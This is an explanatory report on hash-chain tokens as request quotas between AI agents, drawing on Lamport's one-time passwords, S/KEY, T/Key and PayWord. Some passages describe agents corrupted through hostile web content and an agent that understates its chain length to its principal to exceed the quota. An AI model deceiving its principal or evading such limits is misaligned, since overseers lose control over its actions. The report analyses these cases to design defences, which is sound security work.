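# Hash-chain tokens as a request quota between AI agents

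## What a request quota is and how a hash chain can count requests

A request quota is a fixed maximum on the number of requests that one party may send another. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks on someone's behalf, and two agents that exchange requests often have different owners. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a proposed architecture for governing such agents, gives the example of Alice's calendar agent contacting Bob's to arrange a meeting. Suppose Alice lets her agent send Bob's at most four requests. Her agent might ask for free times, propose a slot, propose another and confirm. Bob's agent should refuse a fifth request.

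A one-way hash chain lets Bob's agent check that limit without asking Alice, or any central server, about each request. The chain is a sequence of values that is easy to compute forwards and infeasible to compute backwards, and the sender uses up one value per request. Leslie Lamport proposed such chains in 1981 for one-time passwords, and *PayWord and MicroMint* (Rivest and Shamir, 1996) used them for very small payments. The governance system *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) uses them to count messages between AI agents.

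Alice, who owns her agent and sets its quota, is the principal ("user" in SAGA and MAGIQ). Her agent is the initiator because it opens the session. Bob's agent is the responder because it answers, and it is also the verifier because it receives and checks the chain values.

### Why a principal would limit requests

Every message that an agent answers uses computing time, which somebody pays for. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the researchers prompted two agents to relay each other's messages. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, here meaning the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. It later turned out that a user had prompted the agents to write more every few messages, so the exchange did not sustain itself. A cap on messages would still have ended it. The exchange cost little money, but others could cost more. The attack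 in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), which works through the tools that an agent calls, makes a single query use more than 60,000 tokens while the agent still completes its task.

The same cap protects the receiving agent. Avizheh and colleagues argue that limits on message count and session length bound the resources both agents use and give "a measure of protection" against denial of service, in which an attacker floods an agent with so much work that it cannot serve anyone else. The protection is partial because Bob's agent still has to receive a fifth message in order to reject it, but rejecting it takes far less computation than running a language model on it.

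A quota also limits the harm that corrupted agents, meaning agents under an adversary's control, can do. Hostile content in a web page or tool may be enough to corrupt an agent, and its owner may not notice for some time. Syros and colleagues call the period in which such an agent can still do harm the "vulnerability window", and they shorten it with a maximum number of requests and an expiry time. If an adversary takes over Alice's agent after it has used two of its four requests to Bob's agent, the adversary has two requests left. Those two may be enough to extract something private from Bob's calendar, because the quota limits how many requests a corrupted agent can make but not what it asks for.

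A quota differs from two more familiar kinds of limit, both described in *Rate limits*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who call its Claude models. A spend limit sets the maximum cost that an organisation can incur in a month, and a rate limit sets the maximum number of requests it can make over a defined period. A rate limit renews each period, so at four requests an hour, Alice's agent could send Bob's 96 in a day and 672 in a week. A quota of four is used up after the fourth request, however slowly the agent sends them. A spend limit counts money, so it allows many cheap requests or a few expensive ones, whereas a quota of four allows four requests regardless of their cost.

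Enforcement also differs. Anthropic can count requests because they all arrive at its own service. Alice's and Bob's agents may talk directly, with no such service between them, and Bob's agent has no reason to trust Alice's agent about how many requests Alice has allowed or how many remain.

### The cryptographic tools

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, which both SAGA and MAGIQ use, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and computing the output takes very little time. NIST, the US government's standards institute, expects such a function to have three properties, each of which makes a particular kind of search infeasible.

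People usually call a hash function "one-way" when it has preimage resistance. NIST's *Preimage resistance* defines this to mean that, given a randomly chosen output, no one can feasibly find an input that produces it. For an ideal 256-bit hash function, the best method is to try inputs until one works, which takes around 2^256 attempts. Second preimage resistance means that someone who already knows one input cannot feasibly find a different one with the same output.

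Collision resistance, which NIST's *Collision resistance* defines separately, means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output, even when free to choose both. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs. For an ideal 256-bit function, finding one takes roughly 2^128 attempts, which is easier than finding a preimage but still far from feasible.

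A digital signature lets Alice vouch for a statement in a way that anybody can check. Syros and colleagues describe a signature scheme as three algorithms. KeyGen produces a private key, which Alice keeps, and a matching public key, which she can give to everyone. Sign takes the private key and a message and returns a signature. Verify takes the public key, the message and the signature, and accepts or rejects. The standard security requirement is that an adversary who can obtain Alice's signature on any messages it likes must still be unable to produce a valid signature on a new message. A quota scheme needs a requirement this strong because an agent may choose part of what its principal signs.

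Collision resistance matters here too. Signature schemes commonly hash a message before signing it. If Alice's agent could find two statements with the same hash, one granting four requests and the other four hundred, it could ask Alice to sign the first and then show Bob's agent the second with the same signature.

A message authentication code lets two parties who share a secret key authenticate messages to each other. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares. An outsider who alters the message cannot produce the matching tag. HMAC, the version in MAGIQ, needs only a hash function and the key. The receiver can use the tag to verify that the message came from the sender but, unlike with a signature, cannot prove this to a third person, because both parties hold the key and either could have made the tag.

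None of these tools prevents replay, which means presenting a credential or message again after it has been used. A copy of a valid signed request is still valid when someone sends it again. To prevent replay, the receiver has to remember something about earlier requests or expect something different each time.

### A chain of four

Alice's agent begins by picking a long random number, the seed s_0. It then applies the hash function H four times:

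s_1 = H(s_0)
s_2 = H(s_1)
s_3 = H(s_2)
s_4 = H(s_3)

The last value, s_4, is the root. Alice's agent sends the root to Alice, who signs the pair (s_4, 4), and the agent passes the pair and the signature to Bob's agent. The root is a public starting point and cannot be used for a request. The four values below it are the chain tokens, each good for one request. These are unrelated to the language-model tokens mentioned earlier.

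The agent must spend the tokens in reverse order of computation, s_3 first and s_0 last, because anyone who sees s_0 can compute the whole chain from it.

For a small example, let H(x) be the remainder when x² is divided by 989, and let the seed be 17. The chain is then 17, 289, 445, 225, 186, and Alice signs (186, 4). Bob's agent verifies her signature, stores 186 and sets a counter to four. For each request, it hashes the token it receives once and compares the result with the stored value. If they match, it replaces the stored value with that token and lowers the counter by one.

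| Request | Token revealed | Check | In small numbers | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s_3 | H(s_3) = s_4 | 225 gives 186 | 3 |
| 2 | s_2 | H(s_2) = s_3 | 445 gives 225 | 2 |
| 3 | s_1 | H(s_1) = s_2 | 289 gives 445 | 1 |
| 4 | s_0 | H(s_0) = s_1 | 17 gives 289 | 0 |

Bob's agent checks one signature at the start and computes one hash per request. It needs to store only the latest token, which also prevents replay within the session. After the first request, it holds 225 and will accept only a number that hashes to 225. If somebody sends 225 again, the check fails because 225 hashes to 186.

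The toy function provides no security because it has two weaknesses that a real hash function must avoid. First, anyone who sees 225 can find the next token, 445, by trying all 989 possible numbers. Second, the function has many collisions. For example, 764 and 225 both hash to 186. A stranger who knew only the root could offer 764, and Bob's agent would accept it. The agent would then reject the genuine token 225, because it does not hash to 764. With SHA-256, it is infeasible to find either the next token or another input with the same hash.

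A token contains no information about the request it accompanies. Rivest and Shamir note that their payments likewise do not specify what the buyer is paying for. An eavesdropper who intercepts s_3 before it reaches Bob's agent could therefore attach it to a different request. One-wayness does not prevent this, because the eavesdropper already has the token. The agents need an encrypted channel, or a message authentication code computed over both the request and the token, so that Bob's agent can reject the token if it arrives with a different request.

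### What restrains whom

The hash function's one-way property prevents everyone except the agent that built the chain from computing unreleased tokens. Neither Bob's agent nor an eavesdropper who has seen s_4 and s_3 can work out s_2. But Alice's agent chose s_0, so it knows every token from the start and could send all four in the first second. The one-way property doesn't limit it to four tokens either, because the agent decided how many times to apply H.

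Alice's agent could cheat by understating the length of its chain. Suppose it hashes twice more after 186, which gives 970 and then 361. It now has a chain of six tokens with 361 as its root, but it sends 361 to Alice and tells her that the chain has four. Alice cannot tell from the root that this is false, because a root is a single value of the same size however long the chain is. If she signs only the root, Bob's agent will receive 970, 186, 225, 445, 289 and 17 in turn, and all six will pass the hash check.

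For this reason Alice has to sign the number along with the root. If she signs (361, 4), Bob's agent accepts 970, 186, 225 and 445, its counter reaches zero, and it refuses 289 even though 289 hashes correctly. The two extra values therefore gain Alice's agent nothing. Alice doesn't need to inspect the chain or know its true length, as long as she signs the number she intends. That number must come from her and not from her agent, which could set its own quota if it could use her signing key. Avizheh and colleagues make the same assumption. In their model, the policy checks and the signing on the principal's side run on trusted hardware, in software that the principal has authorised.

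In MAGIQ, the agent builds the chain and the principal signs the end of it, so the limit on the agent depends on the signed length and on a verifier that counts the tokens. The hash function itself would limit the agent if Alice picked the seed s_0 at random, built the chain of four herself and handed it over. To get a fifth token, the agent would then have to find an input that hashes to s_0, which preimage resistance rules out.

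In the payment scheme of Rivest and Shamir, the buyer can include the chain's length in the signed statement, but does not have to. She builds and signs the chain and pays for whatever she spends, so a longer chain only means that she may owe more, and the seller has no reason to object. With a quota, however, the agent that builds the chain is also the one the quota is meant to limit.

Bob's agent could enforce the quota without a hash chain. Alice could sign a statement that her agent may send four requests, and Bob's agent could count them as they arrive over an authenticated channel and refuse the fifth. The chain protects Alice's side against a false count. Bob's agent cannot produce the third token, s_1, until Alice's agent reveals it, so it cannot claim three requests when it has received two. Anyone who later sees the signed root and the last token spent can check the count by hashing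 the token until the root appears, since the number of hashes equals the number of requests. Signing each request separately would give the same evidence, but signatures take much more computation than hashes, which is why Rivest and Shamir used chains.

The quota holds only if the verifier enforces it. A corrupted responder could accept requests beyond the quota, so Avizheh and colleagues claim no guarantee when both agents in a session are corrupted. An honest verifier must also keep a record of each signed root until it expires. Rivest and Shamir warn that a seller who forgets a root before then can be tricked into accepting the same root and tokens again.

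Bob's agent cannot prevent reuse elsewhere by remembering past requests. The pair (s_4, 4) names neither Bob's agent nor the session, so Alice's agent could take the same signed chain to Carol's agent, which has never seen it and would count to four again. To prevent this, the signed statement in the payment scheme names the seller, and MAGIQ includes the other agent's identity and a session number in the input to every hash in the chain.

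## One-time passwords from hash chains, 1981 to 2017

Bob's agent checks chain tokens the way a computer checks passwords in a scheme from 1981. *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (Lamport, 1981) describes the scheme, which was meant to let people log in to a remote computer over a line that an intruder might be tapping. In a later note on the paper, Lamport calls the idea "a cute hack" and names two systems that use it, the S/KEY login system and Rivest and Shamir's PayWord payment scheme.

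A login system has no reason to ration logins, and a user who reaches the end of a chain starts another. But its designers had to decide how a verifier should handle lost, stolen and repeated tokens, and how long a chain can safely be. A quota scheme faces the same problems and must also keep an accurate count of requests.

### Lamport's scheme

An intruder can learn an ordinary password by reading the computer's password file or by listening on the line. A careless user can also give it away, which Lamport says no password protocol can prevent. By 1981, many systems stored only H(x), the hash of the password x, to guard against intruders reading the file. At login, the computer hashed what the user typed and compared the result with H(x). An intruder listening on the line could still learn x, because the user sent it at every login.

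Lamport's remedy is to use a different password for each login. He considers two simple ways to do this. The user could choose 1,000 passwords in advance and give the computer the hash of each, but then both sides would have to store 1,000 values. Or the user could send the hash of the next password during each login, but if a fault or an intruder garbled that message, the computer could not check the next login. A hash chain avoids both problems because each password is also the value the computer needs to check the next one.

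The user picks a random seed s_0 and hashes it 1,000 times to get the root, s_1000. She delivers the root to the computer by a tamper-proof method. Lamport suggests copying it from the screen and carrying it to the computer centre. She sends s_999 at her first login, s_998 at her second, and so on down to s_0. The computer hashes each password once, checks that the result matches the stored value, and then replaces that value with the password, as Bob's agent does with tokens. The stored value isn't secret, but the computer must prevent anyone from altering it.

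A recorded password is useless after the computer has accepted it, because the computer then accepts only the value one step further down the chain. Recording many passwords doesn't help either. Suppose an intruder has recorded the first 987 passwords, from s_999 down to s_13. Hashing s_13 forwards produces all the earlier ones, so they add no information. To work out the next password, s_12, the intruder would have to get back to it from s_13, which the one-way property rules out.

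### S/KEY and the Internet standard

Bellcore, an American telecommunications research company, turned the idea into software called S/KEY, described in *The S/KEY One-Time Password System* (Haller, 1995). The user remembers a pass-phrase instead of a random number. Her software joins it to a short public label and hashes the result to get the start of the chain. (Haller calls this label the "seed", but it is not the s_0 of this report.) By changing the label, she can use the same pass-phrase on several machines or make a new chain when the old one runs out. Each password is 64 bits long, and the software can turn it into six short English words for her to type.

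The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, later adopted a version of S/KEY, set out in *A One-Time Password System* (Haller, Metz and colleagues, 1998). The server begins each login with a challenge that specifies a hash function, a counter and the label. If the challenge is "otp-md5 487 dog2", for example, the user must reply with s_487 from the chain they make with MD5 and the label dog2. The server checks the reply as in Lamport's scheme, and after a successful login it requests s_486 next.

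The counter falls at every login, so the user eventually has to start a new chain. Haller reports that people often did this by increasing a digit at the end of the label and resetting the counter to between 500 and 1,000. The standard requires the server to check that either the label or the pass-phrase has changed. Otherwise, the new chain would contain the same values as the old one, and passwords recorded by an eavesdropper would become valid again. The standard also recommends that the user send one more password from the old chain when she sets up the new one, which prevents a passer-by at an unattended terminal from installing their own chain. A user who logs in with her last password therefore has none left to authorise the new chain.

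A quota depends on the chain running out, which is only a nuisance when the chain supplies passwords. If Alice's agent could register a new root without her approval, it could exceed a limit of four requests, so each new root needs a new signature from Alice. Her agent should also pick a random 256-bit seed, which nobody can guess, rather than derive the seed from a pass-phrase as in S/KEY, where anyone who sees the root can test likely pass-phrases against it.

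### Lost messages and the count

Lamport's scheme can recover when the user and the computer are at different points in the password sequence, which may happen if a message is lost. If the user is ahead, the computer repeatedly hashes the password it receives until it reaches its stored value, so no extra message is needed. If she is behind, the computer requests a later password.

The small chain from the previous section, 17, 289, 445, 225, 186, shows how this works. Suppose Alice's agent sends 225 with its first request and 445 with its second, and neither message arrives. Bob's agent still has 186 stored when 289 arrives with the third request. It hashes 289 three times, getting 445, then 225, then 186. The match proves that 289 is the third token and that the sender could have produced the first two, since anyone who has 289 can compute them.

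Lamport uses the same property to recover from a crash. Suppose the operators restore the computer from a backup in which it was waiting for password number 374. The user may already have sent that password, and an intruder may have recorded it. If users log in at most once an hour, and less than two hours passed between the backup and the crash, the user can't have gone past number 375. The computer should therefore ask for number 376, which it can check by hashing it three times and comparing the result with the old stored value. A quota verifier needs a similar rule, because if Bob's agent restarted from an old backup without skipping ahead, it would accept tokens that Alice's agent had already used. Skipping ahead may waste a few unused requests, but it never allows more than the quota.

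The number of hashes between the root and the latest token equals the number of requests Bob's agent has accepted if the agent requires every token in turn, but is only an upper limit if it accepts gaps. In the example, 289 is three hashes from the root, but Bob's agent has received one request.

Bob's agent could lower its counter by three or by one. Lowering it by three leaves one request, which matches the one token Alice's agent has left. But the lost messages then count towards the quota, so an attacker who can block traffic can use up Alice's quota without Bob's agent answering anything. If Bob's agent lowers the counter by one, the lost messages don't count, and it still answers at most four requests. But an agent that had secretly built a chain of six could then use the two extra tokens to replace the lost ones. Its last token would be six hashes from a root that Alice had signed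 for four, and somebody who inspected the record later could not tell whether messages had gone missing or Bob's agent had ignored the limit. Subtracting the whole gap is therefore safer where the count will serve as evidence.

Gaps also weaken Alice's protection against a false count. Once Bob's agent has 289, it can compute 445 and 225 and claim that it received three requests. Alice's agent can avoid this by resending a lost request with the same token until it gets an answer, and only then using the next token. Bob's agent would have to recognise a repeated request and resend its earlier answer without redoing the work.

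A verifier that accepts gaps must reject a skipped token that arrives late, because anyone who has seen 289 could have computed 225. It must also limit how many times it hashes a value in search of a match, or a stranger could keep it busy with random numbers. The number of requests left is a natural limit. With four left, Bob's agent needs at most four hashes to accept or reject a token.

### False servers and intercepted tokens

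S/KEY users reveal whichever password the server's challenge asks for. In 1996, Chen and Mitchell pointed out in *Comments on the S/KEY user authentication scheme* that an attacker who impersonates the server once can therefore get every remaining password in the chain. The attacker sends the user's current label with the counter set to 1, the user's software replies with s_1, and the attacker hashes s_1 forwards to compute the others. This became known as the "small n" attack, where n is the counter. The attacker could also ask only for the next password, whose number is easy to predict, and use it on the real server before the user does.

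Chen and Mitchell offer two defences and consider neither ideal. The user can keep the counter and label herself, so that no server can request a value far down the chain, but a false server could still collect her next password. Alternatively, the server can sign its challenges, and the user's software can refuse to answer any without a valid signature. That appears to stop the false server completely, but the real server must then keep a signing key secret, and the main attraction of S/KEY was that the server had no secrets to keep.

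*Remote user authentication using public information*, by Mitchell, later described a scheme that resists false servers without signatures or secrets stored on the server. The user holds many secret keys, and the server stores a message authentication code made with each. At each login the server picks about half of the keys at random, and the user reveals those. A false server can collect one random selection of keys, but the real server will almost certainly pick a different one. With 35 keys, the chance of guessing the selection in advance is below one in a billion. The user replaces all her keys after each login. The scheme is much heavier than a hash chain. Mitchell's worked example uses more keys so that the scheme survives interrupted logins. In that example, the two sides exchange about 8.5 kilobytes per login, compared with eight bytes for an S/KEY password, and the user computes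 392 authentication codes.

An agent with a quota can easily use the first defence, since it built the chain and knows how many tokens it has used. It should never reveal a token just because the responder asks for it by number. A corrupted responder might say that it had lost its place and ask for the last value, 17. If Alice's agent complied, it would give away all four tokens at once, and the responder could then claim that she had used up her quota.

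A token is also vulnerable on its way to the verifier. An attacker who intercepts a password before it arrives can send it to the server and log in as the user. Lamport's claim that no amount of tampering with the communication will let an intruder impersonate the user is true of passwords the user hasn't yet sent, but not of one in transit. Haller and colleagues are more careful, saying that their standard protects against eavesdropping and replay but not against active attacks such as taking over a session. They recommend IPsec, a set of protocols that secures internet traffic.

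An eavesdropper could sometimes steal a password without blocking the message, by watching a user send the first five words, guessing the sixth and submitting the whole password before she finished. The sixth word contains only nine bits of the password and a two-bit checksum, which leaves 512 possibilities. The standard requires every server to defend against this race. One way is to allow each user only one login attempt at a time, with a time limit so that an attacker cannot lock her out by leaving an attempt open. Agents send a whole token at once, so there is no last word to guess. An attacker can still steal a token by intercepting it, which is why agents need the encrypted channel or message authentication code described earlier.

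### How chain length affects security

A longer chain is easier to attack if every step uses the same hash function. In *Binary pebbling algorithms for in-place reversal of one-way hash chains*, Schoenmakers (2017) estimates that finding a valid next token for a chain of n values takes about 2^128/n attempts, if the hash function has 128-bit outputs and behaves like a random function. For a chain of 2^32 values (about four billion), that is still about 2^96 attempts.

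Every value on the chain is a target for the attacker, because hashing forwards from any of them leads to the root. In the small example, 700 is not on the chain, but it hashes to 445, then 225, then the root, 186. An attacker who knew only the root and happened to start at 700 could keep hashing until they reached 186 and see that the value just before it was 225, the first token. With n values on the chain, each attempt is about n times as likely to succeed as an attempt to invert a single hash.

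Kogan, Manohar and Boneh (2017) had to deal with this loss in *T/Key* because their design needed a very long chain. They wanted to replace the six-digit login codes that authenticator apps show, which change every 30 seconds. To check those codes, the server has to store a secret for each user, and anyone who breaks in can steal them all. T/Key uses a hash chain instead, so the server stores no secrets. The phone builds a chain of about two million values and moves back one step every 30 seconds, so the chain lasts about two years.

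The chain's long life gives an attacker who steals the root from the server about a year to look for the value a million steps back before it becomes valid. With S/KEY's 64-bit passwords and a single hash function, a chain of this length could be broken in only about 2^43 attempts, compared with about 2^54 for a chain of length 1,000.

T/Key lengthens the passwords to 130 bits and adds the step number, in the form of a time, to the input of each hash. Every hash also includes a random value called a salt, which is different for each chain. The step number in effect gives each step its own hash function. An attacker who reaches a chain value by hashing with the wrong step number gains nothing, because hashing onwards from there no longer follows the chain. For example, if 700 led to 445 only under the function for step four, it would not help an attacker who needed to reach 445 at step two.

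Kogan and colleagues prove how much this helps. Let N be the number of possible values and T the number of hashes the attacker computes. If every step uses the same random function, the best attack on a chain of k steps succeeds with probability proportional to Tk/N, a result they credit to Håstad and Näslund. If the steps use independent random functions, the probability of inverting the last step is at most (2T + 3)/N, regardless of the chain's length.

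Their proof bounds the chance that each hash computation succeeds. To succeed, the attacker must at some point apply the function for some step and get the chain's value at that step. An input that isn't on the chain gives that value with probability at most 1/N. The attacker may also guess the preceding chain value, with probability about 1/N as long as they have ruled out only a small share of the possibilities. Together these give about 2/N for each computation, so the chain is at most about twice as easy to invert as a single hash. For a chain of two million values, the loss falls from 21 bits of security to one.

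Kogan and colleagues show that a chain of k different hash functions is not k times harder to invert than a single function. As the hashing goes on, more and more inputs lead to the same output, and on average about k starting values lead to the same root. An attacker can therefore try random starting values, hash each through the whole chain and succeed with probability about T/N.

For the complete login system, Kogan and colleagues prove a bound of (2T + 2k + 1)/2^130, even against an attacker who can read everything on the server and obtain passwords at times of the attacker's choosing. This gives the security of an ideal 128-bit function. The proof treats the hash functions as random, a standard idealisation that SHA-256 cannot satisfy exactly. It also excludes computation done before the chain exists. The salt makes such preparation much less useful, and they prove a separate, weaker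 bound for it. That bound covers inverting the entire chain. A real attacker could choose which part to invert, and they leave this case open.

The security lost to chain length hardly matters for a quota between agents. With SHA-256, a chain of four loses two bits out of 256 and a chain of a million loses about 20. MAGIQ nevertheless puts an index in each hash, which also lets Bob's agent detect a misreported chain length. If the steps run from 1 to 4 and Alice signs the number four, Bob's agent must check the first token with the function for step 4. If Alice's agent had built six steps and reported four, it would have made the root with the function for step 6, and its first token would fail the check.

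The index makes gaps slightly harder to handle. Bob's agent has to know a token's position to choose the right functions, whereas without the index it could hash the token repeatedly and see whether the root appears. Trying all four positions in turn would take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 hashes, so the sender should state the position with each token. T/Key's server works out the position from the clock. When a user logs in a week after her last visit, the server hashes her password 20,160 times, once for each 30-second slot that has passed.

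T/Key's users skip most of the chain, so its length limits how long they can use it, not how many times they can log in. Somebody who logs in once a week for two years sends about 104 of the two million values. T/Key is therefore more like a rate limit of one login per 30 seconds than a quota. The time slots also reduce the damage from interception, because a stolen T/Key password expires shortly after its slot ends, while an unused S/KEY password stays valid indefinitely. An attacker who uses a stolen T/Key password immediately can still get in.

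### Storing the chain

The agent uses the values in its chain in the reverse of the order it computes them, so it must either store them or compute them again. It can keep every value, which takes the most memory, or keep only the seed and hash forwards from it for each token. Lamport also describes a compromise, in which the user saves every kth value and hashes forwards from the nearest earlier one. In 1981 he expected a single hash to take a couple of milliseconds and suggested keeping the saved values on a cassette tape.

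Jakobsson, in *Fractal Hash Sequence Representation and Traversal*, found a much better compromise for long chains, in which both the number of stored values and the work for each token grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Schoenmakers explains the idea with a chain of 16 values, x_0 to x_15. The agent starts by storing five of them: x_0, x_8, x_12, x_14 and x_15. It can reveal x_15 and x_14 immediately, and it gets x_13 by hashing x_12 once. After revealing x_12, it needs x_11, so it hashes forwards three times from x_8 and keeps x_10 for later. The stored values move down the chain as the agent reveals tokens. If the agent computed each value only when it was needed, some tokens would take much longer than others, since reaching x_7 from x_0, for example, takes seven hashes. Jakobsson's method spreads out the work by starting on those hashes while the agent is still revealing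 earlier tokens.

The table compares the four methods. The checkpoints are three steps apart in the short chain and 1,000 steps apart in the long one. The figures for Jakobsson's method follow from Schoenmakers' formulas, with the chain lengths rounded up to 16 and 1,048,576 values.

| Method | Chain of 10: values stored | Chain of 10: most hashes per token | Chain of 1,000,000: values stored | Chain of 1,000,000: most hashes per token |
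|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every value | 10 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Keep only the seed | 1 | 9 | 1 | 999,999 |
| Keep checkpoints | 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Jakobsson's method | 5 | 3 | 21 | 19 |

*Almost Optimal Hash Sequence Traversal* (Coppersmith and Jakobsson, 2002) roughly halved the hashing, to about ten hashes per token for a chain of a million tokens, with slightly more storage. T/Key uses ordinary checkpoints because Jakobsson's method moves one step at a time, and a phone may need to jump a month ahead. With 20 checkpoints on a two-year chain, a 2016 phone took 14 seconds to build the chain and about half a second to produce a password.

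The agent must keep its stored values as secret as the seed, because anyone who reads one can compute every token above it. Goyal's *Construction and Traversal of Hash Chain with Public Links* proposes a different kind of chain, with "breakpoints" at fixed intervals, that lets the user keep the intermediate values in public storage.

An agent with a small quota doesn't need methods for reducing storage, because it can store the whole chain. Each SHA-256 value takes up 32 bytes, so a chain of ten takes up 320 bytes. Even a chain of a million needs only 32 megabytes.

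## Signed chains as spending limits, 1996 to 2004

A login server that uses a hash chain keeps a counter only to track which password to request next. Nobody else relies on the number or could check it. In Lamport's scheme, the user delivers her root to one computer, and only that computer's records connect the root with her. A dishonest operator could claim that she had logged in 500 times by making his own chain and entering its root under her name.

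A seller who accepts chain tokens as payment has to convince a bank or card company of the count, because the payout depends on it. Rivest and Shamir solved this in PayWord, the half of their 1996 proposal that uses hash chains, by having the buyer sign the root. Anyone with her public key can then confirm that the chain is hers and count how much of it she has spent.

### A ten-cent purchase

PayWord involves a user who buys, a vendor who sells and a broker who settles the accounts. Suppose Alice is the user and Bob runs a website that charges for its pages. Alice first opens an account with the broker, giving it her credit card number, public key and delivery address over a secure channel. The broker sends back a signed certificate with her name, key and address and an expiry date, perhaps a month away. The certificate may also include terms such as a credit limit for each vendor. By signing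 it, the broker promises every vendor that it will pay for the tokens Alice spends before the certificate expires.

When Alice first visits Bob's site each day, her browser makes a fresh chain and signs a commitment to it. The commitment contains Bob's name, her certificate, the root and the date, and it can also include the chain's length. Bob checks Alice's signature, the broker's signature and the dates without contacting the broker. Each payment after that is one token and its number, 20 or 30 bytes in all, with no signature.

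Suppose most pages cost one cent and Alice makes a chain of 25 tokens with root s_25. She reads seven pages and then an article that costs three cents.

| Step | What the sender sends | What the receiver checks | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice opens the chain | Certificate and signed commitment to s_25 | Two signatures and the dates | 0 |
| Alice buys seven pages | s_24, s_23 and so on to s_18, one per page | One hash per page | 7 cents |
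| Alice buys the article | s_15, numbered 10 | Three hashes of s_15 give s_18 | 10 cents |
| Bob claims payment that evening | The commitment and s_15, numbered 10 | Alice's signature, and ten hashes of s_15 give s_25 | 10 cents |

Alice pays for the article by skipping s_17 and s_16. In a login system, a gap like this means messages have gone missing, but in PayWord it means a larger payment. A quota verifier could use PayWord's rule to count a large request as several small ones.

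The broker sees only the last token Bob received. It pays Bob ten cents from Alice's account and can process the whole day's claims overnight. Alice buys on credit, so she owes nothing for the 15 tokens she did not use.

### Similar schemes from 1995 and 1996

Several groups had the same idea within a few months. Pedersen wanted telephone callers to pay for each unit of time during the call (*Electronic Payments of Small Amounts*, technical report, August 1995). Anderson, Manifavas and Sutherland wanted readers to buy journal articles by the page (*NetCard*). In December 1995 they learned that three other groups had developed similar systems: Pedersen's, Rivest and Shamir's, and one at IBM's Zurich laboratory. The IBM group, Hauser, Steiner and Waidner, built theirs on IBM's existing protocol for card payments (*Micro-Payments based on iKP*, 1996). *Micro Payment Transfer Protocol (MPTP)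 Version 1.0*, by Hallam-Baker, is a draft specification for a variant of PayWord.

The designers disagreed about who should make the chain. In the first version of NetCard, the bank makes the coins in "sticks" of 100, and the customer links them with hashes and signs the result. Anderson and colleagues found it tiresome for the bank to handle so many coins, so in their second version the customer makes the whole chain, as in PayWord. She also signs the number of coins and the value of each. Pedersen's payer signs the length of the chain too. Both schemes are therefore closer to a quota than PayWord, where signing the length is optional.

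### What the signed root proves

If Alice disputes Bob's bill, he can show a third party her signed commitment and s_15, which together prove that she released ten cents' worth of tokens to him on that date. To claim an eleventh cent, he would need s_14.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a customer in San Francisco who buys pages from a German publisher at 37 pfennigs each. She signs a chain of 100 coins and reads 22 pages, so the publisher claims 8.14 Deutschmarks. The bank divides the claim by the price to get 22, hashes the last coin spent 22 times and compares the result with the root.

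Pedersen proves that a payee cannot claim more than it received, provided that nobody can alter the signed statement and that the hash function is "one-way on its iterates". This means that a value made by hashing a random input many times must still be infeasible to invert. The usual definition of one-wayness concerns a single hash of a random input, but most values on a chain are hashes of hashes, and repeated hashing could in principle lead into a small set of values that are easy to invert.

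His proof shows that anyone who could overclaim could also invert the hash function. Suppose Bob had a method for receiving ten tokens from a chain of 25 and claiming eleven. An attacker who wanted to invert some value y, made by hashing a random input 15 times, could use Bob's method as follows:

1. The attacker hashes y ten more times and gives Bob the result as the root of a chain of 25.
2. The attacker pays Bob ten tokens, the last of which is y. They can do this without knowing anything below y, because all ten tokens come from hashing y forwards.
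3. Bob claims eleven tokens by producing a value that hashes to the root in eleven steps.
4. The attacker hashes that value once. If the result is y, they have found an input that hashes to y, which is supposed to be infeasible.

If the result is some other value, it still reaches the root in ten steps, as y does. The two sequences must therefore meet, and at that point two different inputs have the same hash, which collision resistance rules out. The attacker must also guess in advance when Bob will stop accepting tokens and which payment he will cheat on. These guesses reduce the attacker's chance of success in proportion to the chain's length and the number of payments, so the proof gives a somewhat weaker guarantee for long chains.

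Bob could still claim too little. If he showed the broker s_18 instead of s_15, the broker would count seven cents. Pedersen points out that a payee can do this but has no reason to. Hauser and colleagues worry that a buyer could intercept the seller's claim and substitute an earlier token. The seller would notice the shortfall and could claim again with the right token. It could also prevent the substitution by signing its claims.

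With a quota, both agents may have a reason to understate the count. A responder that ignored the limit could show an inspector an early token, and the initiator would have no reason to object. The signed root and a token therefore prove only that the initiator released at least a certain number of tokens.

The tokens also don't show what Alice received in return. Hauser and colleagues say that each token proves only that the buyer wanted to pay for something. They suggest adding a message authentication code that covers the token and a description of the product. This prevents an outsider from changing the order, but it cannot settle a dispute between Alice and Bob about what she ordered.

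### The cost of signatures and hashes in 1996

Rivest and Shamir estimated that in one second a typical 1996 workstation could make two RSA signatures, verify 200 or compute 20,000 hashes. Computing a hash was therefore about 100 times faster than verifying a signature and about 10,000 times faster than making one.

At those speeds, Alice's computer would take four seconds to sign eight payments separately, but with PayWord it computes one signature and 25 hashes in just over half a second. Bob's computer would take 45 milliseconds to verify eight signed payments and the broker's certificate, but with PayWord it verifies two signatures and computes ten hashes in 10.5 milliseconds.

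Alice saves signatures only if she buys several things from the same vendor. If she buys one page from each of eight vendors, she has to sign eight commitments and saves nothing. Rivest and Shamir accept that the extra signing may become noticeable for a user who switches rapidly between vendors.

Hauser and colleagues suggest a second kind of broker for such buyers. Alice has one chain with the broker, and the broker has one with each seller. When she wants a page, she sends the broker her next token and a description of the page, and the broker pays the seller with the next token from its chain with that seller. Alice then needs only one signature for all her sellers, but the broker has to take part in every purchase and could become a bottleneck.

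### Why each chain has one vendor

If Alice's commitment named no vendor, she could spend the same tokens on Bob's website and on Carol's. This is double spending, and it can occur whenever two verifiers accept the same tokens without comparing records.

In PayWord, Carol rejects a chain that Alice has made out to Bob. The second version of NetCard also includes transaction data, such as both parties' names and the date, in every hash, much as MAGIQ does for a session.

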